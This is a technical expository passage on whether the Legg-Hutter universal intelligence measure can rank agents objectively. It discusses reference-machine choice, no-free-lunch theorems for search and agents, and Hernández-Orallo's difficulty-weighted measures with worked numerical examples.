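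In the Legg-Hutter measure, the relevant output is an environment's number in a list, so renaming the outputs reorders the list. One order gives the simplest number to the environment that rewards pressing left, and another gives it to chess. Allowing only simple reorderings would not avoid this problem, because whether a reordering is simple depends on the machine we use to measure it. Müller's proofs cover only his own random walk, but he argues informally that other approaches will face the same ambiguity.

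We could also give up on a stationary distribution and average over the machines with weights we choose. For sequence prediction, Young finds that an average that includes all universal machines yields the same class of priors as single machines do, so choosing the weights amounts to choosing a machine.

### Short compilers in both directions

A simpler rule starts from one ordinary machine U and accepts another machine only if each can run the other's programs with a short compiler. This should exclude machines that give very short programs to complicated and unusual environments. Leike and Hutter consider this rule and give upper bounds on the compiler lengths for their own bad machines.

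| Bad machine | Extra bits to run it on U | Extra bits to run U on it |
|---|---|---|
| Indifference prior for a lifetime of m steps | K(U) + K(m) + a constant | m |
| Dogmatic prior for policy π | K(U) + K(π) + K(ε) + a constant | log₂(1/ε), rounded up |

Here K(U) is the length of the shortest program that makes U emulate itself. K(m), K(π) and K(ε) are the complexities of the lifetime m, the policy π and the margin ε.

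The rule works fairly well against the indifference prior. If an agent lives for a million steps, the construction adds a million bits to every program, which exceeds any reasonable limit. But it adds only 20 bits if the agent lives for 20 steps.

The dogmatic prior requires far fewer bits. With ε = 0.01, running U on the dogmatic machine takes only 7 extra bits, because 2^7 is the first power of 2 above 1/ε = 100. In the other direction, most of the length the policy adds is K(π), which is tiny for a policy such as doing nothing or always pressing left. An interpreter for one ordinary programming language written in another usually takes thousands of bits. A limit on interpreter length loose enough to allow both languages would therefore also allow a dogmatic machine for a very simple policy. It would exclude dogmatic machines only for complicated policies, although we most wanted to exclude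 the machines that put doing nothing near the top.

Leike and Hutter themselves object that the rule only moves the choice to the first machine. The two compilers between a pair of machines are the same whichever machine we start from. So if the dogmatic machine is close enough to U to be acceptable, someone who started from the dogmatic machine could apply the same rule and accept both.

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) suggests that everyone agree on a "Schelling point" reference machine, one that people would tend to pick even without consulting each other. They could still write programs in any language by adding an interpreter. It also recommends choosing a machine that keeps the constants in the paper's theorems small, and argues that the exact choice then matters little.

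This is reasonable for theorems about prediction, where a small constant does little harm. Agreeing on a machine would also let researchers compare their ranking results, just as agreeing on the metre lets them compare lengths. But measuring in feet instead of metres doesn't change which of two objects is longer. A different machine might put the same two agents in the opposite order, so the ranking would still fail the convention test.

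### A trial on one ordinary machine

How much results differ between ordinary reference machines is partly an empirical question. Shane Legg and Joel Veness collected some early evidence for their 2011 paper, *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Their reference machine was BF, a programming language with eight symbols. Six move a pointer along a tape, change the number under it and form loops, and the other two read input and write output. Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so that environments could be unpredictable.

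Legg and Veness generated each environment by picking symbols at random until an end marker came up. Short programs appeared more often, so the sample needed no further weighting. In each cycle, the program could read the agent's past actions and then wrote a reward and an observation. They threw out programs that never used the agent's input or never produced output, along with those that ran for more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. About 90% of programs finished in time.

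They compared five learners with an agent that acted at random. The simplest learner kept an average reward for each action and ignored its observations. Three others used versions of Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. The most advanced, MC-AIXI, approximates AIXI by learning a model of its environment and simulating possible futures. Most of the tests used 10,000 sampled programs, but MC-AIXI was too slow for that many.

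In runs of 100,000 cycles, the agents ranked in the expected order, with random action lowest, followed by the simplest learner, the three Q-learners and then MC-AIXI. In shorter runs, the other agents kept their order but MC-AIXI fell relative to them, apparently because its more complex model took longer to learn. The ranking therefore depended on the length of the test as well as on the agents' abilities.

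Legg and Veness also varied the machine. They changed the number of symbols on the tape from 5 to 2, 10 and 20, gave the observations more space, swapped the positions of the reward and the observation, and raised the limit on computation. None of this changed the results qualitatively. But all these machines are versions of BF, and the compilers between them are probably short. Legg and Veness call their result a single data point, though they find it encouraging that it came from their first choice of machine.

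They also describe how a different language would shift the weights. A machine like Lisp would give more weight to environments that are easy to describe with lists, while one like the logic-programming language Prolog would give more weight to environments with a structure of logical rules. An agent designer would then make the fastest progress by working on whichever kind the machine weighted most heavily. The trial didn't include either machine, so it can't show whether the order would stay the same with them. It's also weak evidence about close pairs such as learners S and D.

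### The machine as an assumption

Perhaps no rule can pick out the right machine because the choice expresses an assumption about the world. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, describes the common Bayesian view that a prior states assumptions we can't justify in any absolute sense. In Solomonoff's theory of prediction, choosing a universal machine is equivalent to choosing the prior's weights directly, so it is no less subjective, even though the theory seems to offer a prior that would suit any computable world. Sterkenburg says this subjectivity is widely seen as one of the main challenges for the theory.

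He also explains why the invariance theorem can make complexity look more objective than it is. If we fix two machines and consider longer and longer strings, the difference between a string's complexities on the two machines, divided by its length, shrinks to zero. But if we fix the string and then choose the machines, the difference can be as large as we like. Ranking two agents is like measuring the complexity of a fixed string, because the agents are given before anyone chooses the machine and nothing grows to make that choice unimportant.

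Sterkenburg is also sceptical of the link with simplicity. The usual construction feeds a machine fair coin tosses, so a program's probability depends only on its length. But feeding universal machines the tosses of a biased coin gives the same class of priors, even though two programs of equal length can then have different probabilities. These predictors are guaranteed to succeed eventually because they give some weight to every hypothesis in the class, and Sterkenburg doubts that a preference for short programs adds anything to this guarantee. Giving some weight to every environment isn't enough for a meaningful ranking, because the indifference and dogmatic priors also do this.

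Leike and Hutter reach a similar conclusion about agents. They describe AIXI as a theory of intelligence relative to the reference machine, citing Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter's 2014 paper *Intelligence as inference or forcing Occam on the world*. They also call the Legg-Hutter measure "entirely subjective". On this reading, an agent's score is the reward we should expect it to earn if we share the assumptions built into the machine. Two people with different assumptions could rank the same agents differently without either making a mistake.

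A theory can still be objective about whatever doesn't depend on the machine. *Realism about the external world* (2026) counts a claim as a prediction of a theory based on universal machines only if the claim holds for every such machine. Some substantial results meet this standard. In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) study agents that predict their own actions as well as their surroundings. They prove that, under a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, which may include other agents. This is because a universe whose agents resemble each other has a shorter description than one whose agents differ.

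Almost none of the Legg-Hutter ranking would meet the same standard, because for any two policies that choose differently while there is still reward to earn, some universal machine reverses their order.

### A machine supplied by the environment

When an agent is part of a larger computation, the computer running that computation is an obvious candidate for the reference machine. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) considers agents inside an environment that is itself a universal computer. Its example is Conway's Game of Life, an infinite grid of black and white cells. The same rule updates every cell, based on its current colour and the colours of its eight neighbours. The Game of Life can run any program, so it could contain an agent as a pattern of cells.

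Lewandowski and colleagues treat this surrounding environment as the canonical reference machine. They use it to define *interactivity*, which measures an agent's ability to keep adapting. An agent has high interactivity if its future behaviour is complex but predictable from its past experience. Since the environment runs the agent, measuring the agent's complexity on that environment seems much less arbitrary than picking an unrelated machine.

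But their measure doesn't rank agents across all environments, and it would be hard to extend it to do so. The Legg-Hutter measure compares agents across every computable environment, and many of these environments are themselves universal computers. If we used each one as its own reference machine, agents in different environments would have no common scale. If we used one of them for all agents, we would again be choosing a reference machine.

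Even in a single world such as the Game of Life, someone has to decide how to write a program into the cells and where to read its output. Müller points out that there are several inequivalent ways to read the output of a Turing machine, and the same is true of a grid. We could choose the physical world as the machine, since all the agents we can test live in it. But then we would need a reason to weight environments by how short their programs are in that world rather than by how often they occur there.

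## Does simplicity weighting escape the no-free-lunch theorems?

One way to try to avoid the assumption built into every reference machine is to give all environments the same weight, which is possible only for a finite set. But the no-free-lunch theorems prove that equal weights can make every method score the same, and some critics have concluded from them that universal intelligence is impossible.

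### When every method ties

Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved the theorem for search problems. A chemist, for example, might want the best of a finite number of drug mixtures, each with one of finitely many recovery rates. A search algorithm uses all the results so far to choose the next mixture to test, and never tests the same mixture twice. Its score can be any measure based on the sequence of results, such as the number of tests before it finds the best mixture. All algorithms get the same average score if every possible way of assigning recovery rates to mixtures has equal weight.

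This happens because, under equal weights, the results so far carry no information about the untested mixtures. Every recovery rate is equally likely for whichever mixture the algorithm picks next. An algorithm that moves towards better results therefore takes as long, on average, to find the best mixture as one that moves towards worse results.

Algorithms can tie even when some functions have more weight than others. Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition, which is that functions must have equal weight if they are permutations of one another. Permutations have the same values at different points. With three points, the functions 1,0,0 and 0,1,0 and 0,0,1 must have the same weight, but 1,1,0 can have a different one. *Minimal Conditions for Beneficial Local Search* (2021) explains why this condition is enough for a tie.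 Even if an algorithm knows how many of the untested points have each value, every arrangement of those values is still equally likely.

The smallest interesting case has two points, each with a value of 0 or 1. An algorithm's score is the value it finds on its first query. The table compares an algorithm that starts with the first point to one that starts with the second.

| Values at the two points | Equal weights | Unequal weights | Unequal weights, swapped |
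|---|---|---|---|
| 0,0 | 1/4 | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| 1,1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 0,1 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| 1,0 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| **Score for starting with the first point** | 1/2 | 3/8 | 1/2 |
| **Score for starting with the second point** | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/8 |

If we count every program, the unequal weights could come from a machine with one 2-bit program each for 1,1 and 0,1, one 3-bit program for 1,0, and one program of each length for 0,0. On this machine, it is better to start with the second point. If we swap the programs for 0,1 and 1,0, it is better to start with the first. The theorem doesn't apply to either machine's weights, but the two machines rank the algorithms in opposite orders.

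### Legg and Hutter's reply

Legg and Hutter list Edmonds (2006) among the critics who think the no-free-lunch theorem makes universal intelligence impossible. They reply that neither the theorem nor any of its standard variants applies to their measure, because it doesn't weight environments equally.

Legg and Hutter's reply establishes only that the original theorem, which uses a uniform average, doesn't apply. All policies might still tie for some other reason, and if some do better than others, the better performers might not be the intelligent ones.

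Unequal weights don't guarantee different scores. If 0,1 and 1,0 each have a weight of 3/16 in the example, and the other weights stay at 3/8 and 1/4, both algorithms score 7/16. Wolpert (2020) argues more generally, in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?*, that we can't choose an algorithm just by showing that the real distribution of problems is non-uniform. For agents with a finite lifetime, all policies tie under Leike and Hutter's indifference prior, which is a universal prior.

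However, no universal prior can make all policies tie if an agent's lifetime is unlimited and rewards are discounted at a fixed rate. Suppose an agent presses two buttons at random in an environment where the left button always gives a reward and the right one never does. The universal mixture gives this environment some weight, so its predictions converge to the truth as the history grows, and they become accurate for both buttons because the agent keeps trying both. After enough presses, the mixture predicts nearly full reward over the next hundred steps for a policy that presses only left, and almost none for one that presses only right. Two policies that act the same up to this point and then differ in this way must have different scores.

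So some policies do better than others on average, at least in the discounted version of the measure. But this holds for every universal prior, even the most contrived, so it isn't an advantage specific to simplicity.

Legg and Hutter also allow that a more general no-free-lunch theorem might limit the scores of computable agents, though not of AIXI. Computable agents can't all fall short of AIXI by a fixed margin, because a large enough lookup table can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. But a theorem might still limit the scores of agents that someone could build in practice.

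### A tie among agents

Search algorithms aren't quite agents, because they never return to a point they have tested. Hibbard proved a no-free-lunch theorem for agents, using a finite version of the Legg-Hutter measure. His environments are finite-state machines with between L and H states. Each machine starts in state 1 and follows a table that gives, for each state and action, the next state, an observation and a reward. The machines with n states share a total weight Wₙ equally. The number of steps in the test can depend on n, so agents can have more time in larger environments.

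Hibbard then adds the condition that no machine may return to a state it has left. Under this condition, every agent's score equals the average of the possible rewards. If the rewards are 0 and 1, every agent scores 1/2.

The proof pairs machines that are identical except for one reward. For example, one machine gives a reward of 1 for pressing left in state 5, and the other gives 0. An agent can't tell them apart before it presses left in state 5, so it is equally likely to do so at any given step in either machine. The average reward for the press is therefore 1/2. Afterwards the agent knows the reward, but it can't use this knowledge because the machine never returns to state 5. The same argument works for every state and action, and for any number of possible rewards.

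The weights Wₙ can take any values that add up to 1. For example, we could halve the weight with each extra state, which would favour small machines much as simplicity weighting favours short programs. All agents would still tie, so favouring small environments isn't enough to reward learning, and the weights also have to distinguish between machines of the same size. Simplicity weighting does this by giving tables with regular reward patterns more weight than random ones.

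Hibbard admits that his condition may seem artificial but argues that the physical universe satisfies it. By the second law of thermodynamics, the universe never returns to exactly the same state. It could also be a finite-state machine, because by one estimate it holds no more than 10^90 bits. People can still learn, because they recognise when a situation resembles earlier ones. But in Hibbard's model with equal weights, an agent can't use its rewards in one state to predict the rewards in any other, however similar the two look. He concludes that a useful measure must weight environments so that agents can predict the future from the past.

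Without the condition, even equal weights can favour learning. Consider four machines, each with two buttons and only one state. Each button always gives the same reward, either 0 or 1, so the machines cover the same four combinations as in the two-point example. Each agent gets two presses. An agent that always presses left averages 1/2 per press. One that starts with left and switches only if the reward is 0 averages 5/8. One that starts with left and switches only if the reward is 1 averages 3/8. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) notes that search algorithms that revisit points escape the original theorem in a similar way. Much of what an agent has to learn is which actions are worth repeating, and the original theorem leaves this out.

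Hibbard also considered building a universal machine that would give all agents nearly equal scores on the Legg-Hutter measure itself. He could give equal weight to programs for all the non-repeating machines of one size. But many of those machines behave identically, and the measure counts each behaviour only once, so the scores would no longer be nearly equal. He says the construction would work if the measure counted every program instead.

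### How large the free lunch is

Simplicity weights break the symmetry required for all algorithms to perform equally well on average, but the advantage some algorithms gain could still be negligible. Marcus Hutter and his colleagues have studied the size of this advantage in classification and in search.

In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) consider an algorithm that sees the correct labels of some items and guesses the rest. If all labellings have equal weight, on average it gets half its guesses wrong when there are two possible labels, and nine tenths wrong when there are ten. Lattimore and Hutter object that equal weights make the past irrelevant, so that even after a thousand years of blue skies, the sky would be as likely to be green tomorrow as blue.

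They replace the equal weights with a close relative of simplicity weighting, in which a labelling's weight is the sum of the weights of all the programs that produce it. They prove that, with two possible labels, 0 and 1, and enough items, some algorithm gets fewer than half its guesses wrong on average. Their algorithm sees all but a fixed number of the labels. If every label it sees is 1, it guesses 1 for the rest. Otherwise it uses a rule that does at least as well as chance. The algorithm gains because the labelling that consists entirely of 1s is so simple that its weight stays above a fixed level as the number of items grows, while the labellings that have a 0 only among the unseen labels lose weight.

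Lattimore and Hutter call this result "extremely weak". The guaranteed advantage comes from one very simple labelling, so the result guarantees no advantage on harder problems.

Their other result is much more informative about learning. It concerns an algorithm that finds the simplest labelling consistent with the labels it has seen and uses it to guess the rest. If the algorithm sees the labels of a small fraction θ of n items, and the true labelling takes k bits to describe, the proportion of wrong guesses is at most about 2k/(nθ). For example, if a million items have a simple description, the algorithm sees a random tenth of their labels, and the labelling takes 500 bits, the bound is roughly 1%. The bound holds for each labelling separately, unlike an average, which one easy problem could dominate.

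The algorithm is incomputable, and the bound also needs well-chosen training data. Lattimore and Hutter illustrate this with sixteen items numbered in binary from 0000 to 1111, each labelled with its first digit. An algorithm trained on the first eight items sees only 0s, so it will probably guess 0 for the other eight and get them all wrong. Choosing the training items at random makes this unlikely. But an agent's experience isn't a random sample, because it depends on the agent's own actions. An agent with a dogmatic prior, for instance, never collects the evidence that would correct that prior. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to the Legg-Hutter measure.

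Search is closer to an agent's situation, because the algorithm chooses what to observe. In *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution*, Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) give each function a weight proportional to 2^−K, where K is its complexity given the sets of points and values. They compare two functions, each of which is 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. If that point is the first in the list, the function has a short description however long the list is. If the point has no short description, specifying the function takes at least about log₂ N bits for a list of N points, or about 20 bits for a million points. For a large enough list, the two functions therefore have different weights even though they are permutations of each other, so the tie disappears. Everitt and colleagues prove that it also disappears when the score is the number of queries an algorithm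 needs to find the maximum.

They then prove that the advantage is limited. For any computable search algorithm, a program can simulate the algorithm on every possible function and output one whose maximum the algorithm finds last. This program needs little more than a description of the algorithm, so its length doesn't depend on the number of points. The function it outputs therefore has at least some fixed weight c, and the algorithm must evaluate, on average, at least c times the number of points to find the maximum.

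The constant may be extremely small. Everitt and colleagues estimate it at around 2^−100 for an algorithm with a 100-bit description, so this bound makes no real difference for any practical number of points.

A related bound applies even to incomputable algorithms. A function with a single 1 among 0s is a needle in a haystack. Each query that returns 0 rules out only one point, so if the needle is equally likely to be anywhere, every algorithm needs to check about half the points on average. These functions are fairly simple, since a description only has to give the needle's position. Together they have at least a fixed share of the total weight, however many points there are. If a 2^−20 share of the weight is spread evenly over the possible needle positions, it adds about half a query to every algorithm's average for a million points, and about 477 queries for a billion.

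These bounds limit how far ahead the best algorithm can get, but they don't make all algorithms perform equally again. Every algorithm needs the same number of queries to find the evenly spread needles, so they can't change the ranking, just as the environment that always gives reward can't. Everitt and colleagues stress that algorithms may still differ substantially. They also conclude that simplicity alone doesn't determine how hard a function is to search.

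### Does the world favour simplicity?

One defence of simplicity weighting is that it describes the world better than equal weights do. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that if no-free-lunch theorems described our situation, general learning would be futile, and that our experience contradicts this.

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, make this defence testable. A classifier that predicts the labels in a data set also compresses them, since anyone who has the classifier needs only a short list of corrections to recover the labels. Random labels almost never have a description that short. The chance of shortening a string of coin tosses by 100 bits or more is at most 2^−99, or about 1.6 × 10^−30. Goldblum and colleagues use this to prove that, for large sets of random labels, almost certainly no classifier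 of limited size can do appreciably better than guessing, even on its training data.

By contrast, when Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the real labels of two image collections and various data tables, most came out much shorter than a plain list. They also rearranged tables of data, on subjects such as clicks and airline delays, into images and gave them to networks designed for computer vision. The networks generalised well even though the tables had none of the spatial structure of a picture. They conclude that very different data sets share a kind of simplicity that one learner can exploit.

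This is good evidence against equal weights, though people tend to collect data sets in which they expect to find a pattern. It is much weaker evidence for halving the weight with each extra bit. Suppose 50,000 labels of ten kinds take about 166,000 bits in a plain list, and a network compresses them to 80,000. These labels are far simpler than random ones, but on a machine where their shortest description took 80,000 bits, the data set would have a weight of 2^−80,000. Much simpler environments account for almost all of the Legg-Hutter score, so the tasks that Goldblum and colleagues show to be learnable could have practically no effect on the ranking.

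Igel and Toussaint, in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*, argue that practical problems are unlikely to have the symmetry a tie between algorithms requires. This symmetry is rare among all possible sets of functions. With four points and two values there are 16 functions, which form 65,536 different sets. Only 32 of these sets contain every permutation of each of their members. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) cites a proof by Maurice Clerc that the theorem fails for certain classes of continuous functions. But the rarity of exact ties doesn't determine which algorithm performs better when there is no tie.

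Relying on evidence about the world also raises David Hume's problem of induction. Past data sets may have been compressible, but expecting the same of future ones assumes that the future will resemble the past. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) accepts that the original theorems no longer apply under reasonable assumptions about the problems, but argues that choosing those assumptions raises the same difficulty. It cites the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who pointed out that we also have to choose the respects in which we expect the future to resemble the past. With simplicity weighting, we make much of that choice when we pick the reference machine.

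### Who gets the free lunch

In the two-point example, the winner queries one point before the other. It doesn't learn anything, and swapping two programs makes it lose. Everitt and colleagues prove that the same kind of advantage exists in larger problems. Whenever the no-free-lunch theorem fails and search algorithms don't all tie, there is some way of scoring them that favors an algorithm that fixes its order of queries in advance, and so ignores everything it observes.

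Wolpert describes an algorithm's average performance, which is a weighted sum like the Legg-Hutter score, as a measure of how well the algorithm suits the heavily weighted functions. Wolpert also proves that, for a finite set of functions, all algorithms tie again if we average their scores evenly over all possible weightings. In the two-point example, every weighting has a counterpart that swaps the weights of 0,1 and 1,0, so neither order of queries scores higher on average.

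Wolpert argues that Lattimore and Hutter assume a prior that favours short programs and then show that some algorithms do better under it, which is consistent with the theorem. Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that simplicity is a bias but call it universal, because it doesn't favour one kind of structured problem over another. The two sides agree on the mathematics but disagree about whether the prior needs further defence, and Wolpert has the better case that it does. Everitt and colleagues argue that treating programs equally is more natural than treating functions equally, but how many short programs a function has depends on which machine runs them.

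A learner needs some bias, so having one is no objection to an agent. In *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search*, Montañez, Hayase and colleagues (2019) define an algorithm's bias towards a target as how much more often its queries hit the target, on average, than random queries would. An algorithm without bias does no better than random queries. Suppose the target is 10 points out of 1,000. If an algorithm has no bias towards the target, at most 2% of the possible sources of information about where to look can let it succeed on half its queries. Montañez and colleagues also prove that an algorithm's biases towards all targets of the same size add up to zero, so any gain on some targets comes with a loss on others. They say successful learning depends on a connection between the target and the available information, which is close to what Hibbard requires of the weights.

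The best evidence that simplicity weighting rewards intelligent behaviour is Lattimore and Hutter's bound for the algorithm that picks the simplest consistent labelling. It shows that, given suitable data, a learner that follows Occam's razor can do well on every sufficiently simple labelling. But the bound covers one incomputable algorithm and doesn't rank other learners. It also doesn't apply to agents that must gather their own data.

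Even the preference for cross-validation, which almost everyone shares, lacks this kind of support. Wolpert imagines two scientists with the same collection of learning methods. One uses cross-validation, testing each method on data held back from its training and choosing the one that does best. The other runs the same tests but chooses the one that does worst. With equal weights on all problems, the two scientists predict unseen cases equally well on average. Wolpert thinks scientists' trust in cross-validation must reflect some shared prior, but says nobody has formalised the assumption it needs. Simplicity weighting doesn't fill this gap on its own, because if we treat the two scientists as policies, the second ranks higher under some choice of universal machine.

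## What happens when environments are weighted by difficulty?

Under simplicity weighting, one extra mistake on an easy task can lower an agent's score more than mastering a hard task raises it. José Hernández-Orallo, a computer scientist at the Technical University of Valencia, instead sorts environments into levels by how complex a policy must be to do well in them, and then chooses separately how much each level counts.

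In *A note about the generalisation of the C-tests*, Hernández-Orallo (2014) starts from the C-test, in which people continue letter series graded by complexity. A person's score is the share of series they continue correctly at each level, added up over the levels. He rejects the common view that the Legg-Hutter measure extends this test to interactive environments. In a letter series, the shortest program that generates the series is both the task and the solution, so the two have the same complexity. But a complex interactive environment can have a very simple solution, so it matters which one we measure. Legg and Hutter use the complexity of the task, while Hernández-Orallo uses the complexity of the solution.

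### Acceptable policies

Hernández-Orallo sets a tolerance ε and calls a policy *acceptable* in an environment if its value there is at least 1 − ε. With a tolerance of 0.1, the threshold is 0.9. Since the threshold applies to the expected result, a policy can occasionally do very badly and still be acceptable. The *difficulty* of the environment is the length in bits of the shortest acceptable policy.

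An environment that always gives full reward ("heaven") has the lowest possible difficulty, and one that never gives any ("hell") has infinite difficulty. Hernández-Orallo (2015) points out in *C-tests revisited* that trivial and dead environments therefore fall at the two extremes of the scale, where a tester can leave them out.

He also considered simpler definitions. A random agent's average score provides only a baseline. An average over all policies, with shorter ones counting exponentially more, would mostly reflect how well the shortest program does. Another option is the policy with the lowest ratio of length to value. In his example, a 1-bit policy with a value of 0.42 has a ratio of 2.38, and a 2-bit policy with a value of 0.78 has a ratio of 2.56, so this rule picks the 1-bit policy even though it does much worse. The last option is the shortest policy that gets the best possible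 value, but a perfect policy may be far more complex than one that makes a single small mistake.

A fixed pass mark can be higher than any policy can reach. In the coin game with fair coins, no policy has a value above 1/2, so with a pass mark of 0.9 the game is as difficult as one that never gives a reward. Hernández-Orallo thinks the exact pass mark matters little, because for every environment there is another with the same structure and rescaled results. But the rescaled environment is a different one, with its own weight. In other papers he avoids the problem by setting the pass mark relative to the best result a policy can reach.

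The shortest acceptable policy may also be a fluke, so he offers a version of the difficulty measure that counts all acceptable policies, with longer ones counting much less. If the only acceptable policy has 20 bits, the difficulty is 20, but it can fall to 9.5 if every policy of 20 bits or more is acceptable.

### Search and running time

A definition based only on length has the odd consequence that a task's difficulty can't exceed the length of any program that can learn to pass it. Suppose a 500-bit program can learn chess, Go and thousands of other tasks well enough to pass. The program is then an acceptable policy for each of these tasks, so each has a difficulty of at most 500, however long the program takes to learn it.

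Counting computation reduces this problem. Hernández-Orallo borrows the idea from Leonid Levin's universal search, a procedure that tries all programs in phases. In phase i, it runs every program of L ≤ i bits for 2^(i−L) steps, so shorter programs get more time. A program of L bits that needs S steps first gets enough time in phase L + log₂ S, and this sum is the new measure of difficulty. If the 500-bit learner needs 2^40 steps for one task and 2^60 for another, their difficulties are now at most 540 and 560, instead of at most 500 for both.

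When results vary by chance, a searcher also has to test a policy several times before trusting it. Hernández-Orallo (2015), in *Stochastic Tasks*, includes these trials in the measure of difficulty. The searcher needs roughly z²σ²/m² trials, where σ² is the variance of the results, m is the margin by which the policy's average clears the pass mark, and z is about 1.96 for 95% confidence. Suppose a 20-bit policy takes 1,024 steps per game, and the pass mark is winning 80% of games. If the policy wins 90%, the searcher needs about 35 games, and the policy's total is 20 + log₂ 1,024 + log₂ 35, or about 35.1. If it wins only 85%, the searcher needs about 196 games, and the total is about 37.6. The task's difficulty is the lowest such total for any policy.

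The number of attempts an agent gets can matter much more. In one example from Hernández-Orallo's *Universal Psychometrics Tasks* (2015), the agent has to output a long fixed text and sees the correct text after each attempt. If the agent gets only one attempt, a successful policy must already contain the whole text, but if it gets many, a very short policy can succeed by repeating the text it saw last time.

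### Averaging within levels, then across them

The score combines the levels in two steps. Let A(π, μ) be 1 if policy π is acceptable in environment μ and 0 otherwise. The score of π is

Ψ(π) = Σ w(h) · [ Σ 2^−K(μ) · A(π, μ) ] / ν(h).

The outer sum runs over difficulty levels h, and w(h) is the weight of level h. The inner sum runs over the environments of difficulty h, and ν(h) is their total simplicity weight. Dividing by ν(h) turns the inner sum into an average between 0 and 1. This average is the share of level h that the agent passes.

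The inner sum again weights environments by simplicity, because a level can contain infinitely many environments, which can't all have the same weight. The C-test didn't have this problem, since there are only finitely many series of each complexity. Hernández-Orallo sees some benefit in favouring simple environments within a level, because good games are often difficult despite having few rules.

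We can choose the weights w(h) freely. The C-test used h^e, where e = 0 counts all levels equally and a positive e favours the harder levels. If we choose w(h) = ν(h) instead, the weight cancels the division by ν(h), and Ψ becomes the Legg-Hutter measure with pass or fail in place of values. The two measures therefore differ only in the pass mark and the weights of the levels.

How steeply simplicity weighting favours low difficulty levels depends partly on how the machine encodes programs. Hernández-Orallo shows this by sorting environments into levels by their own complexity. If there is one environment of each complexity, a level's weight halves with every added bit. But suppose programs consist of 4-bit characters, one of which marks the end, and every program defines a different environment. One more character then gives 15 times as many environments, each with 1/16 of the weight, so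 the level's total weight falls by 1/16. With 12-bit characters, it falls by 1/4,096. The totals must still shrink eventually, whereas Hernández-Orallo thinks harder levels should count for at least as much as easy ones.

### Equal weight for each solution

Within a level, one policy may work in many simple environments while another works only in a few complex ones. The first would then account for most of the level's weight. Hernández-Orallo therefore also considers giving equal weight to every policy of length h, which is possible because there are finitely many. Each policy's weight is then divided among the environments where it is acceptable, with simpler environments getting more.

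Taken literally, the 2014 formula for this version would count some easy environments at every level of difficulty. For example, every policy is acceptable in an environment that always gives a reward, so an agent would get credit for passing that environment at every level. To prevent this, the formula needs to keep the condition that an environment at level h has no acceptable policy shorter than h bits.

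The same idea underlies *policy-general intelligence*, a proposal from 2017. *AI Generality and Spearman's Law of Diminishing Returns* (Hernández-Orallo, 2019) describes it as assuming a uniform distribution over solutions at each difficulty and aggregating over a range of difficulties. Hernández-Orallo presents it as a way to reconcile the no-free-lunch theorems, which make general intelligence look impossible, with measures based on simplicity. Equal weights on all possible outcomes make all agents tie, but equal weights on solutions don't, because an agent that learns from reward can find many different solutions, while a fixed policy passes only the tasks that its own behaviour solves.

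### Response curves

An agent's *response curve* plots the share of tasks it passes against their difficulty. If every difficulty level has a weight of 1, Ψ is the area under this curve. A larger area means the agent passes more tasks, harder ones, or both.

The area under an agent's curve can be finite only if the curve falls towards zero quickly enough. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe plot imaginary curves for four agents against the complexity of environments. As complexity increases, one agent's average reward settles at 0.15 and the other three settle at 0.2, so all four areas are infinite. Averaging over more and more levels doesn't help, because the averages approach 0.15 and 0.2 whatever the agents do at the simpler levels. The three agents that settle at 0.2 would tie even if one of them was much better than the others at everything simple. Simplicity weighting has the opposite fault here,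 because it makes the scores depend almost entirely on the simplest environments.

Defining difficulty by the shortest acceptable policy solves this problem. Suppose a policy is 80 bits long. If it is acceptable in some environment, the shortest acceptable policy there can't be longer than 80 bits, so the environment's difficulty is at most 80. The policy passes nothing above level 80, so the area under its curve is at most 80. This bound depends on having a pass mark. If partial rewards counted, even a very simple policy could collect some reward at every level, and its curve might never reach zero.

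The guarantee no longer holds when difficulty includes running time, because a short policy might solve very difficult tasks by computing for a huge number of steps. The tester then has to limit the number of steps, use weights that shrink at high difficulties, or test only a finite range of difficulties. Hernández-Orallo suggests that a maximum difficulty of 200 bits would be more than enough for any agent that people could build, because searching among 200-bit policies without prior knowledge is very hard.

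The curve also contains information that the area under it does not. Two agents can have the same area even if one is better at easy tasks and the other at hard ones. Hernández-Orallo says that which strength matters more depends on what we want to evaluate.

### Two agents and four levels

Both scores in this invented example use the share of tasks each agent passes, and they differ only in how they weight the difficulty levels. Agent P passes all the easiest tasks but hardly any difficult ones. Agent Q fails a fifth of the easiest tasks, perhaps because it is slower to settle on an answer, but does better than P on the harder levels.

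| Level | Simplicity weight of the level | P passes | Q passes | P's lead with simplicity weights | P's lead with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1.0 | 0.8 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 | −0.05 | −0.4 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 0 | 0.4 | −0.025 | −0.4 |

With simplicity weights, P scores 0.725 and Q scores 0.7. If each level has a weight of 1, P scores 2.0 and Q scores 2.6. Most people would probably prefer the second ranking, but it depends on how many levels the test includes. If the tester stopped after level 2, P would lead by 1.8 to 1.6 even with equal weights. Equal weights are also only one option. P ranks higher whenever each level counts for less than about 56% as much as the one before, and Q ranks higher above that ratio.

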